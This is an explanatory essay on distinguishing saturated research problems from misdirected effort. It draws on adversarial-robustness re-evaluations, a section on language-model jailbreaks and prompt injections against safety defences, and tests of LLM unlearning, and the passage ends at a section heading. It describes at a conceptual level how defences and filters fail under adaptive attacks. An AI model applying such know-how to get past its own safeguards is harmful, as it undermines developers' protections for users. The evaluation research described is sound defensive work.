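# How to tell an exhausted research problem from misdirected effort

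## What saturation and misdirected effort are, and why they look alike

A research subfield is a group of researchers who work on one recognisable problem with shared methods and tests. Some subfields publish many papers while making little progress on their shared problem, and this can happen for two opposite reasons. Under *saturation*, more effort would achieve little because there is little left to gain anywhere in the problem. Under *misdirected effort*, researchers gain little from the part of the problem they now work on but would gain more from another part. That other part is usually the *core difficulty*, which researchers must solve to reach the stated goal, as opposed to the parts that are easiest to measure.

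The distinction matters to anyone deciding where to work or what to fund. Saturation is a reason to leave a problem, while misdirected effort is a reason to stay and change what one works on, because much progress is still possible. A funder who mistakes misdirected effort for saturation drops an open problem just when more people are needed on its hard part. A funder who makes the opposite mistake keeps paying for refinements to a problem that is almost finished.

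### What one more unit of effort would gain

Suppose a funder can pay for one more year of a researcher's time. The *current gain* is the progress that year would bring if it were divided among topics the way the subfield's effort is now, so that a topic with 60% of the effort gets 60% of the year. The *best gain* is the progress it would bring if it were spent on the most productive topic anywhere in the problem. In a saturated subfield, both gains are small compared with what the same year would achieve elsewhere. When effort is misdirected, only the current gain is small.

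Papers, citations and test scores are evidence about the current gain. The best gain depends on work that nobody has done yet, so the record contains no direct measurement of it, and saturation and misdirected effort therefore look alike from outside. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a series of posts on prioritising research, treats the value of extra work as a comparison between two futures, with and without the extra investment. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that once a class of machine learning models becomes popular, follow-up work and tuning improve it further, and nobody finds out how much the same time, computing power and talent would have improved a different class.

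A falling rate of progress doesn't distinguish the two states either. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefit B of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources R invested, so that B = k log R + c. The gain from one more unit is then k/R. A subfield that has received ten times as much work gets a tenth as much from the next researcher, even though each doubling of the total still adds the same benefit. Under this model, even a healthy subfield slows down. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, cites an estimate that US research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. It discusses one explanation that doesn't depend on discoveries running out. Chu and Evans argued in 2021 that large fields slow because newcomers must get through a vast literature before they reach the frontier, while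 citations keep going to the established canonical papers.

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) gives an economic model in which competent researchers leave the better topic alone without making any mistake. The simplest example has two researchers and two problems, one worth more than the other. A lone researcher solves a problem with probability p. Two researchers on the same problem solve it with probability q, which is less than 2p because they partly duplicate each other's work.

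Suppose one researcher has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem, two working on the same problem have a 0.75 chance, and the two available problems are worth 15 and 10. If both researchers work on the more valuable problem, the expected value is 0.75 × 15 = 11.25. If they split up, it is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.5, so they ought to split up. They won't, because each expects half of 11.25, or about 5.6, from staying and only 5 from moving. The second researcher adds just 3.75 to the total on the crowded problem, and the rest of that 5.6 comes from reducing the colleague's expected return. Researchers who follow the average return on a topic will overcrowd it, because the subfield benefits only from the marginal return.

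The number of researchers in this model is fixed, so crowding one problem leaves too few for others. The crowded problems are those with the highest expected return per researcher. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that these can be small improvements in a fertile area, since very valuable problems often have a low chance of success. Bryan and Lemus (2017) reach a related result in *The direction of innovation*, where firms race for projects that are easy but less valuable. Firms also chase some difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value for themselves, so effort can be misdirected toward either easy or difficult projects.

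Those models are about firms, but Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, describes a selection process in a research community. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In Wentworth's example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where people can't check. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves the field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep funding him. When this happens across a field, most of the people left in it are working on easy things. Wentworth concedes that the easy things could still be the right ones. The process would fill a field with easy work whether or not that work was misdirected, so it shows how misdirection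 could arise but not that it has.

In *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, Qiu (2026) makes a gentler version of the complaint about a different field, arguing that ready-made models, public datasets and short publication cycles make it rational for each researcher to begin with whatever is easiest to measure. Researchers also keep publishing when a problem is saturated. Dehghani and colleagues describe researchers competing for the last 0.01% on tests that the wider community has stopped following.

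### Other conditions with the same symptoms

An *exhausted method* is an approach that can make little further progress on a problem that other approaches could still advance. The researchers may be working on the right part of the problem but need a new technique. Mathematicians can sometimes show that a method is exhausted with a *barrier result*, a proof that a whole family of methods cannot go beyond a stated limit. Without such a proof, repeated failures with one method are weak evidence about the others.

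With a *faulty measure*, the scores don't match what researchers have achieved. Qiu separates benchmark progress (a better number on a fixed dataset), method progress (a better technique under stated conditions) and problem progress (a better solution to the real task), and notes that none of them guarantees the next. For instance, many datasets for sharpening images contain low-resolution pictures made by digitally shrinking sharp ones. A real camera loses detail in other ways, so a method that is ideal for the dataset can be consistently wrong on real photographs.

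Scoring errors also matter. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to check AI agents' repairs of real software bugs. For the median agent, strengthened tests rejected 17.7% of the repairs that the original tests had passed. A faulty measure often leads to misdirected effort, because people work on what the test rewards. But the two are separate problems, and fixing the test sometimes shows that the work was sound.

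Finally, researchers may be working on the core difficulty and making slow progress. Over a year, both the current gain and the best gain can then be low, as in saturation, even though much is left to gain in total. Someone who looked only at next year's returns would leave such a problem too early. Output alone also doesn't distinguish this slow work from misdirected effort, so one has to look at what the papers are about.

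### Why a flat leaderboard cannot decide

In AI research, the most visible symptom of a stalled subfield is a flat leaderboard. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule for comparing methods, and its leaderboard is flat when the best systems all have nearly the same score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In *benchmark saturation*, the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling. In *stagnation*, the scores are also indistinguishable but not near the ceiling. Both terms describe the benchmark, which can saturate while the research problem behind it is far from solved.

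They assembled 60 text benchmarks for language models, mostly from the evaluation reports of major developers and from highly cited papers. For each one they took the scores of the top five models and computed a saturation index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the first and fifth scores, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them, meaning roughly how large a gap chance alone would produce on a test of that size. For scores that are proportions of correct answers,

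SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n ]

where n is an effective number of items. By default Akhtar and colleagues set it to the square root of the real number, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't swamp the comparison. If the gap is small next to chance error, S is close to 1. If the gap is large, S is close to 0.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, classed as high, and 14 of those reached 0.9. In a joint regression, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. The trend with age is modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five, a difference that isn't statistically significant in the raw comparison. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private. Benchmarks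 curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

A small calculation shows an awkward property of the index. It compares two leaderboards for a benchmark with 10,000 items, which the default shrinks to an effective 100. Both leaderboards have the same two-point gap between first and fifth place.

| First and fifth scores | SE (n = 100) | R (n = 100) | S (n = 100) | S (n = 10,000) |
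|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 and 0.90 | 0.040 | 0.49 | 0.78 | less than 0.000001 |
| 0.42 and 0.40 | 0.070 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.0003 |

The index is higher on the leaderboard where the models fail most of the items. Chance error in a proportion is largest near one half, so a two-point gap in the middle of the scale is weaker evidence of a real difference than the same gap near the top. The formula has no separate term for distance from the ceiling, so nothing offsets this effect. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a proxy for the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition.

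A high index therefore means that the top models are tied, but the raw scores are needed to tell whether they are tied near a perfect score or well below one. Two of their own cases show the difference. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and S is 0.92. On LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly to keep its questions out of training data, S is even higher, at 0.99, but the leaders score only about 79%.

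The last column of the table shows how much the effective number of items matters. When every item counts in full, both gaps are far larger than chance would produce. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this setting on their data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five bands. So the finding that "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" depends partly on a setting that another analyst could reasonably choose differently.

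Raw scores are limited evidence of whether a benchmark is exhausted. On SWE-bench Verified, the ten best agents span 3.6 points, and Dong and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of them. Yet the agents still have room to improve, since each solves 76–80% of the tasks and together they solve 91%. Dong and colleagues also scored the same runs in two ways on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When they graded each run pass or fail against the median human contestant, the top ten models tied completely, with S = 1.00 on a slightly different version of the index. When they used graded credit, including credit for beating the median human, the models fell into three distinct groups and S dropped to 0.03. Because the runs were the same, the tie came entirely from the pass/fail scoring.

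A plateau can also mean that little or nothing is left to gain, whether scores are low or high. Qiu observes that if two different scenes produce the same photograph, no method can tell from the photograph alone which scene it was, so scores on such a problem may level off well below 100% and still be as high as possible. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a coding benchmark whose faulty tasks were repaired. The strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of the correctly graded tasks. They have mastered this test, but how much that tells us about software engineering in general depends on how well the tasks represent it.

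### Four signals

Telling saturation from misdirected effort takes evidence from outside the usual benchmark. The first place to look is a *stress test*, a harder test of the same goal, built to expose failures that the benchmark misses. If a problem is nearly exhausted, methods that do well on the benchmark should also do well on the stress test. If the effort has gone into an easier substitute for the problem, benchmark scores rise from paper to paper while stress test results stay poor. Lower scores on new items don't by themselves show misdirected effort, since newer models may still improve on older ones. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites computer vision studies in which fresh test data shifted models' absolute accuracy but largely preserved the progress of newer models over older ones.

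They also give a reason to keep checking. On four language-model benchmarks, they built entries to exploit leaderboards that reveal results task by task. In about 95% of trials, the entry came first on the reused test items but not on held-out ones. This happened in just under half of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new overall records. How often this happens in ordinary model development is an open question.

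An *adaptive evaluation* is a test designed after seeing a method, to make that method fail. The signal is the share of a subfield's papers that include one. In a saturated subfield, we would expect many papers to include one and few methods to fail. When effort is misdirected, most papers report only fixed tests, and the occasional adaptive evaluation makes methods fail badly. A low share is harder to interpret without the results of those evaluations, because it shows only that few people have looked.

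Most researchers can't afford to experiment at *frontier scale*, the size of model, data and computing power behind the strongest current AI systems, so they test on smaller models and hope the gains carry over. In a saturated subfield, established methods should still work at frontier scale, and new ones should add little to them. If effort has instead gone to what is cheap to test, gains that look solid on small models shrink or disappear on large ones. Some gains were never real at any scale, because the older method was not tuned as well as the new one. A *baseline audit*, which reruns old and new methods under equal conditions, can reveal this. The two diagnoses are harder to separate when large models no longer have the original problem, so a method designed to fix it no longer helps. For anyone choosing a topic, this amounts to saturation, even though it looks as if the method failed.

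The remaining signal is the judgement of specialists. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way of collecting it, such as a survey with defined scales. Under saturation, specialists should struggle to name anything important that their subfield has left untouched. Under misdirected effort, they should keep naming the same few difficulties, and few papers should address them. Wentworth's post is a judgement of this kind from one person, who takes it as given that most alignment researchers avoid the hard problems and expects many of them to disagree. A survey can at least show how widely others share such a view. It also has to cover why a difficulty is untouched. If the reason is that nobody has any idea how to begin, as Alice found, moving people onto it would gain little for now.

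## Adversarial examples in image classifiers: a decade of defences tested too weakly

Research on adversarial examples shows what adaptive evaluations can reveal, because other researchers have repeatedly re-tested its published results. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. With images, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. A *defence* is a change to the model or its training intended to keep its answers correct despite such alterations.

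Much of the work uses one standard version of the problem, in which models classify images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each pixel stores its colours as numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each number by at most 8, or about 3% of the range, a limit written as 8/255. *Ordinary accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share it still gets right whatever the attacker does within the limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this problem, includes an undefended classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

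Real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that a model that fails under the limit will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. The limit also gives researchers a precise claim that an experiment can refute.

### Why a fixed test overstates a defence

Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure. An image x with label y counts as correct only if the model f gives

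f(x′) = y for every x′ that differs from x by at most 8/255 in each number.

A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 such numbers and each can take up to 17 values within the limit, so nobody can try every alteration. Random sampling doesn't help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas an attacker looks for failures on purpose.

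In practice, testers search for harmful alterations and count the images on which they find one. Each one they find is a real failure, but the search can miss others, so the measured score is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. A weak search leaves the score too high. Many standard searches use the model's *gradient*, which describes how its error changes as the pixels change. Some defences make the gradient useless to the search while leaving the harmful alterations in place, which researchers call *gradient masking*. The score then goes up although the model is no more robust.

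An adaptive evaluation guards against this. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) specify that the attacker can use knowledge of how the finished defence works and is restricted only by the *threat model*, the stated conditions on what an attacker can know and change. If the defenders then modify their method, they need a new adaptive evaluation. A standard set of attacks, however strong, can't replace one because its designers tuned it on earlier defences.

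The way testers combine several tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose two tests each make a model fail on half of the images, but on opposite halves. The model scores 50% if testers report only the result of the stronger test, but zero if they count an image as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under both. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by its worst result, since an attacker can choose a different approach for each one.

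### What happened when outsiders re-tested the defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They selected the papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, leaving out two that offered mathematical proofs. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Six of those failed completely under adaptive evaluation, and one partly.

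The remaining two defences held up. Both used *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model to classify altered images correctly. The stronger one, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at roughly the standard limit on how much an image can be altered.

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen more defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences. By then, most authors were attempting their own adaptive evaluations, but all thirteen defences were still weaker than reported, and most added no robustness at all. The table shows some results from both re-evaluations, all on CIFAR-10 at roughly the standard limit.

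| Defence | Re-evaluated by | Accuracy in original tests | Accuracy in adaptive re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
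| ME-Net with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | 43.9% |

Thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net each left the model less robust than adversarial training alone would have. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this can happen because adversarial training depends on finding harmful alterations during training. If the added component hides them from the search, the model never learns to resist them. Mixup inference added almost nothing to its base model, which already scored 42.5%.

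The errors in the original evaluations were often mundane. One defence, which combined several deliberately varied models, had a reported accuracy of 48% under a smaller perturbation limit than the standard one. Tramèr and colleagues began by running an existing test for longer and with better settings, which cut accuracy to 10%. They conclude that the tools for a proper evaluation already existed and the problem was how people used them.

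Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to cover different ideas, not at random, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the whole literature. Carlini also worked on both re-evaluations, so they aren't fully independent. But the measured drops are hard to dispute, because Tramèr and colleagues released their code and the teams behind twelve of the thirteen defences accepted that the attacks worked. The other team didn't reply.

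Further evidence comes from a different group, Croce and Hein, who built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), they used it to re-evaluate more than 50 defended models and often found that the published figures were more than ten percentage points too high.

### The best robust accuracy so far

AutoAttack became the standard test, and RobustBench uses it to rank CIFAR-10 models. When someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model, the leaderboard also records the lower robust accuracy. The top model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it as number one in June 2026.

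Comparing a robust model's accuracy under attack with its own accuracy on unaltered images understates the loss, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images too. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5% on unaltered images. On the same images, the robust models scored 12 points lower on average, and the leading robust model scored about 6 points lower. Under attack, the leading model's accuracy is about 26 points below the ordinary classifier's score on unaltered images.

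Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, with 75.28%. That model adds a component called MeanSparse to the one by Bartoldson and colleagues, and its figure comes from AutoAttack. An adaptive evaluation recorded on RobustBench reduced it to 73.10%, so an apparent gain of 1.6 points over the original model became a loss of 0.6. MeanSparse's developers also added it to another model, which had scored 71.07%. The combination scored 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the adaptive evaluation. These corrections are much smaller than those of 2018 and 2020, but both turned a reported improvement into a decline.

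In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported a higher figure, 76.63%, for a defence that uses randomness when it classifies an image. The test used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages over 20 random draws. The paper calls the result "adaptive robustness", but AutoAttack is a general attack suite that wasn't designed for this defence. Randomised defences have a poor record under re-evaluation, so 76.63% isn't yet comparable with the leaderboard's 73.71%.

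### The move to language models

Many of the same researchers now work on language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (ICML 2026) that this shift has made progress harder, because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of their main examples are *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to produce content its developer has tried to block, and *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads while working for somebody else.

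It is easy to tell whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, because the model either names the right class or doesn't. A successful jailbreak has to produce harmful output, and harm has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues point out that people without specialist knowledge struggle to judge whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. Jailbreaks also have no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit. Harmful output is unacceptable whatever the input, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything, and some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model.

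Those definitions matter for building defences. When the attacker's options are limited, researchers can sometimes prove that a defence works, or at least train against something close to the worst case. They have no comparably efficient way to search for the worst case in text, and skilled people still find attacks that automated methods miss. Developers therefore tend to train against attacks they already know about.

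Evaluation has new sources of error too. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack. A useless model that refuses every request would therefore get a perfect score. If the defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, it can score nearly perfectly while making the same mistakes as the judge. Companies also update their commercial models without announcing it, so a later team may be unable to repeat an experiment on the same system. Rando and colleagues find similar problems in six research areas, including the removal of knowledge from trained models.

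Rando and colleagues also set out four opposing views, one of which is that researchers have moved from toy problems to the real ones, which were always this complicated. They accept that demonstrating a real security hole is useful even when nobody can define the harm exactly. But they think research aimed at scientific understanding should use narrow, formal problems. Because a decade of work didn't solve the small image problem, they see little hope of solving a much vaguer one.

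Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because an image classifier must label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, whereas a language model should never explain how to build a bomb. One reply is that the same knowledge can come out in many forms, for instance through a series of harmless-looking questions. Some researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by monitoring the model's internal activity, but similar detectors for adversarial images later failed.

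Some developers accept that no single defence will be reliable, so they combine several to make failures rarer. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but they object that outsiders can't properly test a complicated, secret system. Such a system may seem safe partly because nobody has examined it closely.

Rando and colleagues see mostly *average-case* progress in newer models, meaning that a typical attack works less often, in reply to the last opposing view, that progress is already visible because these models are harder to attack than older ones. They see very little *worst-case* progress, since a determined attacker can still get harmful output from most models. Cutting the success rate of a typical attempt from 10% to 0.1%, for example, would matter a great deal if most attackers gave up quickly. But someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance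 of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who learned from each failure should do better than that.

This distinction is the strongest part of the paper, but the subtitle's claim that research on language models "Is Not Making Any Progress" goes further than the evidence. If evaluations are as unreliable as Rando and colleagues describe, the safer conclusion is that nobody can tell how much worst-case progress there has been. The limited evidence available does favour their view. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) re-evaluated twelve defences for language models with adaptive attacks and found them far weaker than most of the original tests had suggested.

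### Counting adaptive evaluations

Comparing subfields by their share of adaptive evaluations requires fixed rules for counting. The first rule defines which papers are eligible, such as every paper proposing a defence at three named conferences in a given year. If there are too many to read, the sample should be random, because famous papers are probably not typical. Papers that prove their defence works need a separate category, since a valid proof covers every attack within the limit it assumes.

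At least two people should then code each paper separately and report how often they disagreed. They need to look at what the authors did as well as what they called it, using questions like these:

- Did someone design a test for this particular defence after its design was final?
- Could the tester use full knowledge of the defence, within the stated threat model?
- Did this test find more failures than the standard ones?
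- Did anyone outside the original team carry out such a test?

Only the first two questions decide whether a paper counts. A "no" to the third is a warning that the test may have been poor. For example, Mixup inference reported that an adaptive attack on one of its models did little better than an attack that ignored the defence, which Tramèr and colleagues treat as a red flag. They also found papers that reused an "adaptive" attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit the new defence.

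Other researchers use "adaptive" differently. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against an "adaptive black-box adversary", an attacker who can't see inside the model. This is reasonable to study, but it doesn't meet a definition that requires full knowledge.

As an invented example, suppose that coders read a random sample of 60 papers and find an adaptive evaluation in 12. The estimated share p is 12/60 = 20%. A 95% interval by Wilson's method, which suits proportions from small samples, is

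[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with n = 60 and z = 1.96.

This gives about 12% to 32%. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the coders had accepted every paper that used the word "adaptive", they might have counted 24 papers, for a share of 40% and an interval of about 29% to 53%. The choice of definition would then change the result by more than the sampling error.

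Published counts of how many defences had adaptive evaluations are rough. Tramèr and colleagues put the share at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. They take the 2018 figure from Athalye and colleagues, who examined nine papers and described all nine as claiming robustness to adaptive attacks. "Almost all" is generous for the thirteen defences of 2020, because the individual case studies describe three of the original papers as having no explicit adaptive analysis.

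The bigger difficulty is that defences kept failing even as the share of adaptive evaluations rose steeply. Once reviewers expect an adaptive evaluation, researchers have a reason to include something they can call one. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of gradient masking and cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began treating the absence of all five as sufficient evidence that a defence was sound. A high share of adaptive evaluations is therefore weak evidence of real gains until outsiders have re-tested some of the results.

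### Misdirected effort on a hard problem

The record from 2018 to 2020 fits misdirected effort well. Many researchers were designing defences that raised test scores and did little else, while adversarial training was producing real gains. On RobustBench, the 2018 model by Madry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the best model from October 2020 has 65.87%. The effort spent on masking gradients would probably have achieved more if it had gone into adversarial training, although nobody can know how much faster progress would have been.

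Adversarial training held up under strong tests, so weak testing doesn't explain why it took until 2024 to add another 8 points of robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data to find out whether more computing power would close the gap. Their best model used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Extrapolating from the smaller runs, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They also predict that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model used, even with unlimited data.

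They also tested people on altered images that had fooled this model. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy would also be about 90%, because around a tenth of the alterations change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from a faulty measure, and a realistic target is about 16 points above the current best model on the leaderboard rather than 26.

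Those 16 points show that the problem isn't saturated. Scaling up the current form of adversarial training looks nearly exhausted as a method, though this rests on an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms and model designs to help. Stronger tests would have spared researchers years of work on defences that added nothing, but researchers who did test well haven't solved the problem either.

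## Removing knowledge from language models: high benchmark scores and harder tests

*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained model. A developer might use it to delete someone's private details, remove copyrighted text, or stop a model from helping people build weapons. Unlearning is one of the areas where Rando and colleagues see the same evaluation problems as in jailbreak research.

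Unlearning originally had a precise goal, defined for a developer who has trained a model on a dataset and must now remove the effect of part of it. That part is the *forget set*, and the rest is the *retain set*. A new model trained on the retain set alone is the *retrained model*. Unlearning succeeds if it makes the existing model behave indistinguishably from the retrained model, using less compute than retraining.

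Language models are usually too expensive to retrain for this comparison, and outsiders rarely have the training data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers have therefore adopted a looser goal, in which the model should stop memorising the forget set and keep everything else. The survey covers more than 180 papers and lists the lack of a strict and consistent definition as an open challenge. The goal is even vaguer when the target is a topic, such as biological weapons, because facts about viruses appear throughout ordinary biology. Another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), also lists deciding what to erase and what to preserve as an unsolved problem.

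Three benchmarks are especially common:

- TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The model can't have learned about these people anywhere else, and the training is small enough to repeat, so a retrained model is available for comparison.
- MUSE uses news articles and books. It measures, among other things, whether a model can still answer questions about the removed text and about the text it should keep.
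- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A good method brings accuracy down to about 25%, the level of guessing, without lowering the model's score on a general exam called MMLU.

### Small changes to the questions

In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 papers from that year and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. The team then made small changes to the benchmarks. These changes were much milder than adaptive evaluations because they assumed a harmless user asking ordinary questions.

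On TOFU, they put two questions in one prompt, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should still know. In their example, a retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to prefer refusals refused both. A third model, using a method called ECO that tries to detect questions about the authors to be forgotten, answered both correctly. Over the whole test, the refusal method and ECO both did much worse on retained authors when the questions came in pairs. *Gradient ascent*, which reverses the usual training step to make the original answers less likely, was less affected by pairing, but its answers about retained authors were already worse without it.

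For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues changed the harmless, unrelated questions that test what the model has kept. They replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data, and left the correct option alone. The original model's accuracy generally rose. RMU, the benchmark's own baseline method, pushes the model's internal response to the forget data in a random direction. With RMU, accuracy dropped by 28%, to near the level of guessing.

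Methods could also do well on these benchmarks without removing any knowledge. Almost every TOFU item contains the author's full name, so a simple filter that searched for the names to be forgotten and substituted a refusal scored at least 99.7% on the forget set and 100% on the retain set. ECO's detector for WMDP relied on the word "college" in a heading that the testing software added to the retained questions. Without the heading, the detector was right only 37% of the time, worse than guessing.

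Multiple-choice scores can hide further problems. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) tested twelve methods on the biology part of WMDP and also asked for free-form answers. The original model's answers agreed with the reference answer 70% of the time. This fell to 2% after unlearning with NPO, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, to 16% with RMU, and to 38% with one of the other methods.

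NPO's figure looks best of these three, but a model that can no longer answer anything sensibly will also do well on a test of forgetting. In the example that Fan and colleagues print, the model produced nonsense after NPO. When they repeated the comparison on a larger model, it couldn't solve any of a set of school maths problems after NPO, but solved 90% of them after RMU.

Scores can also fall while the fact remains in the answer. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), the question was which language an author writes in. Unlearning reduced the probability the model gave to the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the new reply still included the word "English".

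### How much of the gain survives further training

Another way to test unlearning is to train the model a little more and see whether the knowledge returns. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PrivUn* with 19 methods for removing private details. In one experiment, they took 424 TOFU questions about authors' birthplaces and dates of birth and applied each method to 20% of them. They then measured how many answers the model still gave, first when asked directly and again after brief further training. They also ran both tests on a retrained model.

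A *transfer measure* gives the share of a benchmark gain that also appears on a stress test:

T = (gain on the stress test) / (gain on the benchmark)

Here the gain is the drop from the original model in the percentage of private details revealed. The benchmark measures this with direct questions, and the stress test repeats the measurement after further training. For gradient ascent, the benchmark gain is 42.45 − 0 = 42.45 points and the stress-test gain is 41.75 − 26.19 = 15.56 points, so T = 15.56 / 42.45 = 0.37.

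| Model | Revealed on direct questions | Revealed after further training | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.45% | 41.75% | – |
| Retrained without the records | 0.00% | 2.13% | 0.93 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00% | 26.19% | 0.37 |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 0.00% | 27.38% | 0.34 |
| Trained to prefer a refusal | 0.00% | 32.14% | 0.23 |
| Trained on shuffled answers | 10.71% | 35.71% | 0.19 |
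| NPO | 5.95% | 38.10% | 0.10 |

Three of the five methods match the retrained model perfectly on direct questions, but at most 37% of any method's gain remains after further training. With only about 85 targeted records, the ranking of the five methods is uncertain, but all of them are far below the retrained model.

For the other 80% of the records, which the methods never received, T instead ranges from 0.67 to 0.91. This doesn't necessarily mean that the methods work better on records they haven't seen, because the targeted records may have been easier to recover from the start. Chen and colleagues report the original and retrained models' scores only for all 424 records together, so we can't rule this out.

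It does show that forgetting spreads to records nobody targeted. When asked directly about these, the models revealed at most 6%. This is a benefit for Chen and colleagues, who want every private record gone, but it would be a failure in the usual TOFU task, where the model must keep its knowledge of the other authors.

Interpreting T also requires a retrained model for comparison. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with private details from the emails of Enron, a former energy company. The original model revealed 14.53% of these details on direct questions but 60.60% after further training, so the stress test could recover far more. The retrained model's T is therefore 3.27, which makes a T of 1 a poor result. Gradient ascent achieves 0.45, or 14% of the retrained model's value.

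RMU achieves 2.91, or 89%, which looks close to real removal. But the model's score on questions about retained news articles fell from 27.35 to 8.35, so some of that protection may come from general damage to the model. T should always appear next to a measure of what the model can still do.

### Whether the stress test asks too much

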